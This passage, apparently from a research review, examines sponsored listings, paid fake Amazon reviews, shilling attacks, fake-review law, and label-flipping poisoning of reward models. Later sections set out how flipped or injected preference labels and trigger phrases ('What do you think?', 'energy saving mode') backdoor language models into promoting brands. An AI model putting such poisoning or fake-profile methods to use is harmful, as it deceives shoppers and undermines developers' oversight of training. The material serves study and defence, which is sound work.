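| Searches where they had lower average star ratings | 44% | 47% | 57% | 60% |

The row for a price ratio of 1.5 is a recalculation. Dash and colleagues write that the top sponsored results were 50% more expensive in more than half of cases, but this must mean more than half of the cases in which they were more expensive at all. For the US, they report a gap of at least 20% in 81% of cases, which can't be a share of all cases because only 71% had any gap. The price difference is still substantial, and Yu found a difference of about 16% among products near the top of the page. Star ratings show no consistent difference.

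The low organic ranks are harder to interpret. Dash and colleagues treat a product's organic rank as a measure of its relevance, but Amazon learns that rank partly from past clicks and sales. A good product that few shoppers have seen will therefore rank low too, and advertising might be how Amazon finds out that it is good. However, Dash and colleagues point out that many advertised products were already well known. In the US, 57% of the top sponsored products for the popular terms had at least 1,000 ratings, while the median product in the US data had 57 ratings. Yu compared top advertisements with the organic results beside them and found that the advertised products typically had less than half as many reviews and had been on Amazon for about a year less. Advertised products on Amazon thus seem to be better known than the average product but less established than the ones they displace.

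### Advertising as information about quality

Sellers often know things about their products that the platform doesn't, especially when a product is new and has no sales record for the ranking system to learn from. If sellers advertise good new products more than poor ones, the decision to advertise is evidence of quality before anyone clicks the ad.

Yang, Sahni and colleagues tested this idea at JD.com, a large Chinese shopping platform, in *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings*. They randomly divided 7,687,390 users between two methods of boosting new products in search results. One method ignored advertising, and the other considered how likely sellers were to advertise each product. Because both groups saw boosted new products, the comparison isolates the value of the advertising data.

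Users who got the advertising-based ranking placed 0.58% more orders on average. The value of their orders was 0.27% higher, but a few very large purchases affect that average, so chance could easily produce the difference. With the top and bottom tenth of users left out, the value was 0.75% higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were clearest among users who had searched at least once in the previous 30 days. Their orders rose by 0.47% and the value of those orders by 0.73%, both measured on a scale that gives less weight to the heaviest buyers. Less active users showed no reliable change. These effects are small, but they suggest better matches between shoppers and products.

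Yang and colleagues also tracked product categories as they adopted the new ranking after the experiment. Orders for new products rose by about 48% relative to other categories, with a plausible range of 7% to 105%. Total orders showed no clear change. If sellers had realised that advertising improved their organic rank, those with poor products would also have had a reason to advertise, making the signal less useful. Clicks on sponsored listings rose by an estimated 12%, but this estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out such a response.

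JD.com used sellers' willingness to advertise as evidence of quality. The experiment supports that use of advertising, but it doesn't show that a platform can safely count sponsored clicks the same way as other clicks.

Jerath, Abhishek and Sharma found at Flipkart that whether good or poor products advertise more depends on the market. They divided about 1.2 million users of its app into three groups and varied where advertisements appeared over eight days. The sponsored share of results ranged from 16% to 26%. In electronics, sponsored listings got fewer clicks and purchases than the organic listings they replaced, and the organic listings nearby did better than usual. MediaPost covered an earlier version of the research, with more than two million users, and put the shortfall at 5% to 20% for clicks and 25% to 30% for purchases. In clothing and footwear, sponsored listings did better than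 the organic ones they replaced.

*The Impact of "Retail Media" on Online Marketplaces* attributes this to platforms' ability to rank some products more accurately than others. A television's screen size and resolution are easy to compare, while a dress may become popular overnight because a celebrity wore it. Jerath, Abhishek and Sharma model a search with one good match and two poor ones. The platform identifies the good match with probability κ, which ranges from 1/3 (a blind guess) to 1. It sells the top position and fills the next one organically, and shoppers never look at the third. If a poor match buys the top position, the good match takes the next one with probability (1 + 3κ) / 4.

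When κ is 1, the good match is sure to get at least second position, so it gains little by advertising. A poor match that doesn't advertise may fall to third place, where nobody sees it, so it will pay more for the ad. When κ is 1/3, the good match would go unseen half the time without advertising, so it has more to gain from the ad. The value of κ changes who wins the ad only if the good match turns clicks into sales at a moderately higher rate than the others. If its advantage is small, the poor matches always outbid it, and if its advantage is large, it always wins.

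Raising the sponsored share by about ten percentage points had no effect on total clicks or purchases in any of Flipkart's categories, because gains and losses in neighbouring positions cancelled out. But in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, Moshary (2025) studied another, unnamed shopping platform that hid all sponsored search results from 3% of its visitors, and found that advertising took sales from organic listings and reduced the total number of transactions. The platform still profited, because its advertising income exceeded the commission it lost. A platform may therefore keep selling positions even when the sponsored products suit its shoppers less well.

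Such experiments can miss the effect of advertising on what the ranking learns. If all visitors share one organic ranking, those who see no advertisements still get results shaped by the clicks of those who do. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* describes the same problem in comparisons of two recommenders that train on each other's data, and confirms in a large live test that it changes the measured effects. One remedy is to train each recommender only on data from its own users, but each then has less data to learn from. A platform could measure the effect on organic rank directly by advertising randomly chosen products, stopping, and tracking their ranks afterwards.

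### When paid exposure informs and when it misleads

Yu's estimates for Amazon agree with the Flipkart results about where advertising helps. Advertising tended to help shoppers most in markets with newer, more varied products, where organic rankings are often less accurate. When Yu simulated replacing every sponsored result with an organic one, consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond the price they pay, rose by 12.6% if Amazon left its commission unchanged. If Amazon raised its commission by the 4.7 percentage points the model predicts, it fell by 4.3% on average, though it still rose in nearly 40% of markets.

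The value of paid exposure to a preference model depends on how much data the model already has about the product and whether it accounts for the exposure. Paid views improve the ranking if B's seller buys enough of them to reveal B's 12% click rate. If A already has thousands of views, more advertising adds little information about A, but it keeps increasing A's lead in a ranking based on raw counts. A seller's decision to advertise is useful evidence of quality when good products gain more from advertising. But in a category like Flipkart's electronics, giving advertisers a higher organic rank would favour the wrong products.

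Badly targeted promotion can also hurt the promoted product. If an advertisement reaches people who are unlikely to want the product, its click rate falls and the platform may wrongly predict that nobody will want it. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) warns that paid promotion can harm good content by distorting engagement data in this way, and proposes bidding software that uses promotion partly to collect data. The software values each showing by the engagement it is likely to bring and by how much it would reduce uncertainty in the platform's click predictions, so it spends more of the budget on showings that would reduce that uncertainty most.

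## Fake ratings and reviews in recommender training

Sponsored listings draw attention to a product but leave shoppers to rate it for themselves. Some sellers also buy ratings. Much of the trade in Amazon ratings happens in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and found about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews. They then tracked the products' ratings, sales and search positions on Amazon.

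### How sellers buy reviews

A seller posts a photograph of the product and some search words in the group. An interested member contacts the seller, finds the product on Amazon using those words and buys it. The seller usually asks the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a long five-star review with photographs. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered cash, $6.24 on average. Amazon labels the review a verified purchase because the reviewer did buy the product.

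Sellers avoid sending a direct link because Amazon's software might notice it. Having buyers search for the product instead may also improve its organic rank, since Amazon reportedly counts the clicks and purchases that follow.

A fake review costs the seller the product itself, plus sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. He and colleagues calculate how many extra real sales would cover that cost. If λ is the share of the price left after production costs and Amazon's commission is 8%, then

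break-even sales = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08).

The seller of a $25 product that costs $20 to make needs about 8.1 extra sales per fake review to break even. If the product costs $15 to make, the seller needs only 2.4. At a given price, the seller of the more cheaply made product has more to gain. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but it may help explain why sellers mostly promote their own products. A verified one-star review of a rival's product costs the full retail price, and other competitors share the benefit.

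Few of the products were new or poorly rated. The median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised the 4.4 average.

### What happened to ratings, sales and search position

After a seller's first Facebook post seeking fake reviews, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Ratings returned to about their earlier level within two to four weeks. Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so the sales increase can't be attributed to fake reviews alone.

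In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, which helped He and colleagues separate the effect of reviews from other causes. Sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge and gained few or no extra reviews. He and colleagues compared these products with others whose sellers had started at different times. In Amazon's sales ranking, a lower number means more sales. The products that got their reviews ended up with a number about 31% lower than if they had followed the same path as the 74. The paper gives the reduction as 45.5%, but its regression result corresponds to 31%. Recruited reviewers bought products in both groups, so their purchases probably don't explain much of the difference.

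When sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell and ratings dropped below their level at the start of the campaign. One-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign began. Two months after the campaign ended, more than a fifth of those products' new ratings were one star.

The one-star reviews are evidence against the theory that fake reviews do buyers little harm. Some economists had argued that good sellers might buy most fake reviews to get new products noticed, much as they use advertising. One-star reviews measure harm imperfectly, since some buyers may have left them to correct an inflated average, but even those buyers thought the product was worse than its rating.

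The gains in search position lasted longer than the gains in sales. Search position improved by about a third during the campaign, equivalent to moving from 90th place to 60th, and had not substantially worsened two months after recruiting stopped. This would be expected if Amazon's ranking had learned from the extra clicks, sales and ratings. However, He and colleagues didn't use the purge to test search position, so price cuts and advertising may have contributed to the improvement.

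Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but usually too late. The median delay was 53 days, while the median Facebook campaign lasted six days. The purchase behind a deleted review also stays in Amazon's records, where it still counts unless Amazon discounts it too. He and colleagues infer from the products' lasting search positions that Amazon wasn't using its organic ranking to punish these sellers, and suggest that it could.

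### How common fake reviews are

No one has a reliable current estimate of what share of reviews are fake. Outsiders can't see the reviews a platform blocks or recognise every fake it publishes. The 43% deletion rate applies only to products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, so it is weak evidence about Amazon as a whole.

*How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*, a summary of the research from the American Association for Physician Leadership, estimates that as many as 4.5 million sellers used the Facebook groups in a year. That is probably too high. In 2020, He and colleagues counted about 23 active groups a day, with an average of 568 requests each, or about 4.8 million requests a year. Many sellers must have posted more than once, so the estimate looks closer to a count of requests than of separate sellers.

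The trade in fake reviews was still active in 2026. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers openly offering free products or commissions, often through Facebook, in return for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), Singapore's competition regulator accused one man of supplying about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and with paid reviewers recruited on Telegram.

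### How a fake profile changes a recommendation

A false rating changes the average that everyone sees, and it can also change what a recommender predicts for particular people. Collaborative filtering uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how someone will rate a product. If two shoppers agree about ten books, one shopper's opinion of an eleventh helps predict the other's.

In a shilling attack, someone adds fake accounts that rate ordinary products much as real shoppers do, then give the target product a falsely high or low rating. Researchers call the ordinary products filler items. Suppose a seller wants the recommender to show a kettle to Maya, who likes coffee equipment:

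| Account | Coffee grinder | Milk frother | Tent | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 4 | 2 | not rated |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Fake account 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Fake account 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

A simple recommender might predict Maya's kettle rating by averaging the kettle ratings of accounts that are within one star of her on each of the first three products. Ben and Chloe are the only real shoppers who qualify, and their ratings alone give a prediction of 2.5 stars. Both fake accounts also qualify, and they raise the prediction to 3.75. If they had given the kettle one star, the prediction would have fallen to 1.75.

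The filler ratings give the fake accounts influence over Maya's recommendations. Without them, the accounts would still raise the kettle's overall average, but the recommender would not match them with Maya. The fake accounts don't affect predictions for Dev, whose tastes are too different.

A larger recommender represents users and products as lists of numbers. Because the fake accounts' filler ratings resemble Maya's, training gives those accounts numbers close to hers. Training on their five-star ratings then adjusts the kettle's numbers to better match those of shoppers like Maya, which raises its predicted rating for them. The distortion lasts until the platform removes the false ratings and retrains the model, or until enough honest ratings outweigh them.

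Older shilling attacks follow fixed rules for rating filler items. A random attack draws these ratings from the platform's overall distribution, while an average attack matches each product's usual ratings. A bandwagon attack gives top marks to popular products, which many real shoppers have also rated. Wang and colleagues explain that defenders can detect such attacks once they know the pattern.

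Sellers who recruit reviewers through Facebook get more convincing profiles without inventing filler ratings, because they look for people who already have an Amazon history, and at least some of that history is likely to be genuine. Frequent fake reviewers can still stand out. During the 2020 purge, Amazon's deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than on particular products.

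### Fake shoppers written by language models

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to produce both fake profiles and their reviews. The model invents a person who would plausibly like the target product. It then chooses other products to suit that person and rates each in light of the earlier ratings, to keep the history consistent. Its reviews of these products emphasise features they share with the target, which can lead a recommender that uses review text to associate them with the target.

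Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on Amazon ratings and reviews for books, car products and pet supplies. The book data covered 3,441 users and 3,569 products, the car data 2,700 users and 3,090 products, and the pet data 880 users and 522 products. They added one fake user for every 20 real ones, or about 172 for books, 135 for car products and 44 for pet supplies. They promoted ten randomly chosen products and averaged the results.

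Two of the recommenders, NMF and NeuNMF, learned only from ratings. The other two were versions of a "dual-tower" model that also used reviews, combining them with the rest of the data at an early or late stage. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target after the attack. Each cell lists the result of the most successful older attack, then that of the language-model attack.

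| Recommender | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (ratings only) | 18.9 / 18.9 | 3.2 / 6.2 | 11.6 / 9.3 |
| NeuNMF (ratings only) | 4.4 / 5.5 | 1.4 / 2.3 | 15.8 / 18.9 |
| Dual-tower, early | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Dual-tower, late | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| Average product | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The last row is calculated for comparison. If every user gets ten recommendations from a catalogue of 3,569 books, the average book appears in 10 / 3,569 of the lists, or about 0.3%.

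The language-model attack raised the target book's predicted rating by 0.74 stars in NMF and 0.91 in NeuNMF, which both used only ratings. It wasn't always the most successful attack, but it was more dependable than the older methods, because the best of those varied from one test to another and a seller wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

The new attack was much weaker against the dual-tower recommenders. The target car products appeared about as often as an average product would, so the attack had little practical value even though it sometimes beat the older ones. It did better with books, where its target appeared in 1.1% of lists in the early version. That share fell to 0.8% when the fake shoppers had randomly assigned personalities, and to 0.7% when Gu and colleagues replaced the reviews with random data.

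The attack grew stronger as the number of fake users rose from 1% to 10% of the number of real users. It also worked better for unpopular products, which have few honest ratings to outweigh the false ones. Users who had rated few products were more likely than others to see the target product, probably because the recommender had less data on their tastes.

In these offline simulations, fake accounts cost nothing beyond the use of the language model. A live shop could make them expensive by counting only verified purchases. The average real user in the book data had rated about 12 books. If 172 fake accounts each bought 12 books at $15, they would spend about $31,000 before buying the target. Paying real shoppers who already have purchase histories would usually be cheaper.

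### Filtering suspicious profiles

Some defences filter out suspicious accounts or ratings before training. Wang and colleagues group these filters into supervised methods, which learn from known fakes; unsupervised methods, which look for unusual clusters; and methods that use a measure of confidence in the data.

Gu and colleagues tested an unsupervised detector, FAP, and a supervised one, BayesDetector. They measured precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and recall, the share of fake accounts that the detector flags. Both detectors did worse against the language-model accounts than against the six older attacks, though the results are plotted without exact figures. Neither detector examined the text of the reviews, so a filter that does might catch more fake accounts. Monitoring the recommender's overall accuracy wouldn't help much, because the new attack barely changed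 it.

Even an accurate filter can remove many honest users when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 172 fake accounts in the book data and wrongly flags 5% of the 3,441 real users. It would remove about 155 fake accounts and 172 honest ones. Honest users with unusual tastes are the most likely to be removed, because they also look different from the majority. A book with a small, devoted readership could therefore lose ratings from the people who know it best.

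Amazon's review deletions provide evidence from a live shop. Deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, compared with 4.24 for those it kept. They were also longer and had more photographs, which a cruder filter might have taken as signs of honesty. The March 2020 purge stopped the affected products from getting the usual boost in reviews, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%. Filtering can therefore work if it happens early enough. But He and colleagues couldn't check each deleted review, so they don't know how many honest reviewers lost theirs.

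### Training that tolerates false ratings

The other type of defence keeps doubtful ratings but limits their influence. Wang and colleagues describe methods in which the model learns how much weight to give each piece of data, and others in which several models improve one another. A platform can also add information, such as product descriptions or pictures, so that the recommender depends less on ratings.

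A simple way to limit the effect of extreme ratings is to use the median instead of the average. If only one fake account had joined Maya's group, the kettle ratings would be 2, 3 and 5. The average would be 3.3, but the median would be 3, closer to the honest average of 2.5. With both fake accounts, the ratings are 2, 3, 5 and 5, and the median of 4 is farther from 2.5 than the average of 3.75. Robust methods like this need honest ratings to outnumber false ones for each product. Fake users may make up only 5% of a platform's accounts but half of those that have rated an obscure product.

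The experiments by Gu and colleagues offer some support for giving recommenders more information. After the language-model attack on books, the target appeared in 18.9% of lists from NMF but in about 1% or fewer from the dual-tower models, which read reviews. These models weren't designed as defences, though, and they differ from NMF in other ways, so the review text may not explain the gap. Reading reviews also gives an attacker something else to falsify. One older attack, which relied on extreme ratings for a narrow set of products, did little to promote the target but substantially reduced the dual-tower models' accuracy.

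Methods that discount unusual ratings can also discount honest ratings from minorities. Suppose 90 buyers give a kettle two stars because its wide handle is awkward, while ten buyers with arthritis give it five because they can grip it. A recommender using such a method will ignore the ten and become less likely to show the kettle to other people with arthritis. Ten fake accounts could produce the same ratings. The recommender might identify the ten buyers as a group if they agree about other products, but fake accounts can agree with one another too. The mistake would barely affect overall accuracy, so a platform needs to measure separately how well it serves small groups.

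### Laws against fake reviews

Consumer law is meant to cut off the supply of fake reviews. In the United States, the main regulation is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-generated reviews, or by people who never used the product. It also bars them from buying reviews they knew or should have known were fake.

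The rule bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, which covers the refunds offered in the Facebook groups. According to the FTC, it also restricts undisclosed reviews by company insiders, company-run sites that pose as independent, and the suppression of negative reviews. Its ban on fake followers and views applies to social media, and the FTC's summary doesn't mention fake clicks on product listings. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with Consumer Review Rule*.

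The FTC began enforcing the rule in December 2025 by sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies. In April 2026, it charged TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, with violating the rule. It alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that customers received free or discounted products for five-star reviews there and on other platforms. The FTC has since finalised a $4 million judgment but will suspend the remainder once TruHeight and its owners pay $750,000. The latest date the complaint gives for the employees' reviews is November 2024, about 17 months before the FTC acted. By comparison, half of the Amazon sellers' Facebook campaigns ended within six days.

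In a larger case that is still pending, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair company, in May 2026 for allegedly creating more than 15,000 fake business profiles on Google Search and Maps. The FTC, which investigated the case, says the company invented five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star reviews and raise its ratings. Fake accounts in a shilling attack raise ratings in much the same way.

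In the largest recent settlement, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it suppressed negative reviews and misled customers about shipping times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein didn't admit liability, and the settlement was still only proposed in early December 2026 (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). Because the payment covers all the allegations, it doesn't show how heavily the FTC penalises review manipulation alone.

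In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, finding that the complaint didn't establish a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, *FTC Updates December 22-26, 2025*, 2026). A business that uses such a tool to create fake reviews can still violate the FTC's 2024 rule against them.

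In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and requires those that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces the Act and can impose fines directly. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the authority had opened 20 investigations by October 2026 and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April. Those totals cover consumer law in general, including cases against an airline and a car-park operator, so they don't measure how strictly the authority enforces the ban on fake reviews.

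## Flipped comparisons in a reward model built from Amazon ratings

Fake reviews add opinions to a shop's data, while bribed annotators or malware can reverse opinions already there. Wu and colleagues measured how many reversals it takes to corrupt a reward model, and one of their tests used Amazon ratings.

### The attacker's goal and budget

The attacker may flip at most B labels and can't edit the items. B represents whatever limits a real attacker, such as the cost of bribes or the number of infected devices. The attacker tries to make the trained model score a target item above other items in a promotion attack, or below them in a demotion attack.

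Wu and colleagues define the goal of promotion as a high probability that the target outscores a randomly drawn item. At 100% success, the target outscores every other item. In most tests they chose the hardest targets, promoting the item that a model trained on unmanipulated data ranked last or demoting the one it ranked first.

The attack also has to go unnoticed. If the model suddenly became worse at predicting ordinary comparisons, its owner might investigate. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the model's accuracy on held-back comparisons after each attack, though they didn't design the attacks to preserve that accuracy. They argue that even a drop of more than 10% might not look suspicious, because people so often disagree about what they prefer.

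### Estimating the effect of each flip

The more elaborate of their two methods estimates how far each possible flip would move the target's score. In the earlier example, product A won 60 of 100 comparisons with product B and led by 0.41. Flipping one of A's wins adds a downward pull of 1, which is divided by the curvature, a measure of how strongly the other labels limit the change. The curvature is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the comparisons, where p is the model's probability that A wins. Here it is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, so one flip lowers A's lead by about 1/24, or 0.042. Eleven flips lower it by about 0.46, to −0.05, which is close to the −0.04 obtained by refitting the model.

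For a linear model with many features, the same calculation uses vectors:

change in the target's lead ≈ −gᵀH⁻¹d.

Here d is the winner's features minus the loser's in the flipped comparison, g is the target's features minus the average item's, and H is the curvature, which is now a matrix. Ignoring H, a flip helps promote the target when the loser differs from the winner in the same ways the target differs from the average item.

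For neural networks, the method has to use gradients instead of features. It treats each flip as a number between −1 and 1, adjusts these numbers in the direction that raises the target's lead, and then flips the B labels with the largest values. An attacker doesn't know which random weights the victim's training will start from, so the method averages its results over several random starts.

H has a row and a column for every weight in the model, so inverting it is impractical for a large network. On the Amazon data, an approximation that avoids the inversion took about five hours per attack. Compressing each item's features to 20 numbers or fewer was more practical.

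### Flipping the comparisons nearest the target

The simpler method, rank-by-distance, doesn't require curvature information. To promote a target, it flips the B comparisons whose losing item most closely resembles the target. To demote a target, it flips the B comparisons whose winning item most closely resembles it. Because the model scores items by their features, the target's score rises or falls with the scores of similar items.

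Wu and colleagues measured resemblance either by the items' features or by the scores they received from a model trained on unmanipulated data. A bribed annotator could do something similar by favouring anything that looks like the briber's product. The method is a practical concern because it is simple, and especially because it often performed as well as the gradient method or better.

### Results on the Amazon ratings

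Wu and colleagues paired up Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and counted the review with more stars in each pair as the winner. The language model BERT turned the text of each review into a list of numbers, which the reward models learned to score. The training set had 4,500 pairs and the test set had 500, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant 45 flipped training labels, and the highest rate, 10%, meant 450.

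They attacked a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and a three-layer neural network. They ran each experiment five times.

| | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs before the attack | 92.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs before the attack | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Poisoning rate at which the best attack reached 100% | 10% | 5% |
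| Better attack | Gradient, by a little | Rank-by-distance, by a lot |

To be sure of success, the attacker had to flip twice as many labels for the linear model as for the neural network. Flipping just 45 labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70% on the neural network. Test accuracy fell only slightly for either model, whether the attacker was promoting or demoting a target. Attacks on five targets at once gave broadly similar results.

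Before the attack, the network was 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the test pairs, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the more fragile model. The network is probably more fragile because its flexibility lets it fit every training label, including the false ones, while the linear model has to compromise between them. The theory in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* is consistent with this explanation. If a model's features are fixed, having more of them raises the minimum number of flips an attack needs. But if training can also reshape the features, as it does in the hidden layers of a neural network, that minimum may be much lower.

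The items in this test are review texts, which stand in for products. The reward model learned to predict which of two reviews had more stars, so a successful promotion makes a scathing review score like a glowing one. No shopper compared the two reviews, which may describe different products. The test shows that a few hundred false labels can control a reward model that reads text, but it doesn't show that they would raise a product's ranking in a shop.

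The number of flips also doesn't correspond directly to a number of fake ratings. The platform derives each comparison from two star ratings, so a seller would have to change a rating to flip a comparison. Changing one review from one star to five could flip all or only some of the comparisons that include it, depending on the other reviews' ratings.

### Why repeated items make an attack cheap

The same method needed far fewer flips on a dataset for making chatbots safer. The dataset contains about 30,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer people considered less harmful. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on it, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. With 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90, Rank-by-distance reached 100% success in both promotion and demotion, and accuracy barely changed. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation.

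Wu and colleagues attribute the result to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so the target answer, or one almost identical to it, appears in many pairs. Flipping those pairs gives the model consistent evidence about that answer and leaves few unflipped labels to contradict it.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, provide mathematics that shows how much repetition can matter. They study a simplified form of direct preference optimisation, and a similar property holds for linear reward models. If the strongest single flip pushes the training by an amount s, then K flips together can push it by at most

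s × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

The coherence μ measures how closely the two most similar flips align, from 0 if they push in unrelated directions to 1 if they push along the same line. The combined push of 90 flips is at most about 9.5 times s when μ = 0, but can reach 90 times s when μ = 1. Repeated items can therefore make the same number of flips more than nine times as powerful. Shops also have duplicate listings and reviews that say only "great product", but the Amazon test didn't measure the effect of this repetition.

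Wu and colleagues then used the poisoned reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and the language model learned the false preference too. This time they picked the target answer at random. Without an attack, the language model chose it less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, it chose the target 93% of the time, and this rose to 93.5% with 3% flipped and 99% with 5% flipped.

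Other datasets were harder to attack. In two of the three simulated robot tasks, the best promotion attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% of labels flipped. The share of flipped labels alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed.

### Filters, noise and majority votes

Wu and colleagues tried several defences that other researchers had designed for ordinary classification. One looks for pairs whose features are statistical outliers. Another trains a model, removes the pairs that the model predicts worst, and trains again. A third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels so that no single label has much influence, then corrects statistically for the noise.

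On the Amazon data, only the ALIBI defence helped much. At a 10% poisoning rate, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. These figures apparently come from the linear model, which was already the more robust one. None of the defences tested on the chatbot dataset made a significant difference, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped.

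Ordinary errors may explain why removing badly predicted pairs fails. Before any attack, the linear model got 7.7% of its training pairs wrong, or about 350. At a 1% poisoning rate, 45 of the training pairs would have false labels, and the filter would remove 68 pairs. Many of those would be unpoisoned pairs that the model predicts badly. The neural network creates a different problem, because it can learn the false labels perfectly and then predict them well.

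Wu and colleagues also recommend changing how developers collect the data. Only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the collection used for the chatbot test, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. Spreading the work among more people would reduce each person's influence, as would having several people label each pair and taking the majority vote. If three of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, labelled each pair and the honest ones always agreed, four dishonest annotators would win the vote on about 0.7% of pairs, or about 0.07% with five annotators per pair.

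The 6% figure also overstates what four annotators could do, because they can flip only the pairs they receive, while the attacker in the main experiments picks the most useful pairs from the whole dataset. If 90 pairs matter most, four annotators out of 70 would see about five of them on average. In the simulated robot and video-game tasks, the attack's success fell fairly slowly when the attacker could access only part of the data, but Wu and colleagues didn't repeat that test with the Amazon ratings.

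### From higher scores to brand mentions

In 2023, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* had already shown that poisoned comparisons could change a language model's style. Its attack, RankPoison, flips selected labels so that a model gives longer answers to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean model for 70.15% of those questions, compared with 54.37% of other prompts.

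*Best-of-Venom*, which followed in 2024, describes an attack that injects new, false pairs. These pairs can influence training twice, because developers may use the same data to train the reward model and to teach the language model to imitate the preferred answers. This helps explain why using separate data for the two steps weakened the attack.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested brand promotion on 22 language models. They altered 3% of a public set of human comparisons. In each altered pair, another language model rewrote the preferred answer to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, and the sentence "What do you think?" followed the user's question as a trigger, a phrase meant to switch on the planted behaviour. The attacker here edits text, which neither Wu and colleagues' attacker nor a user who only votes on a model's answers can do.

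Fu and colleagues compared how often the poisoned and clean models mentioned the brand after direct preference optimisation. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, for questions that included the trigger.

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 72.1 |
| Mistral | 4.2 | 86.1 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6 | 14.3 |
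| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the brands about as often as clean ones, so a routine check would probably miss the attack.

A low figure in the table doesn't show that a model is safe. When Fu and colleagues changed the trigger to "energy saving mode", the increase in Tesla mentions by Llama-3-8b rose from 5.6 to 93.6 points. Triggers that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best. Most users would never type such a phrase by accident, but someone shopping for a dishwasher might type "energy saving mode".

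The brand mentions could also make answers worse. A language model acting as judge rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14b's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred answers 58% of the time, compared with 34% for the version poisoned to mention Starbucks. Phi-2, a smaller model that rarely mentioned the brands, had no similar drop.

In a separate PoisonBench test that is closer to label flipping, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of another dataset and added the trigger to those questions. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by less than 12.

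Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly in a straight line. For Tesla mentions by Llama-3-8b, they fitted

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about 4.2.

| Poisoning rate | Predicted share of answers mentioning Tesla |
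|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |

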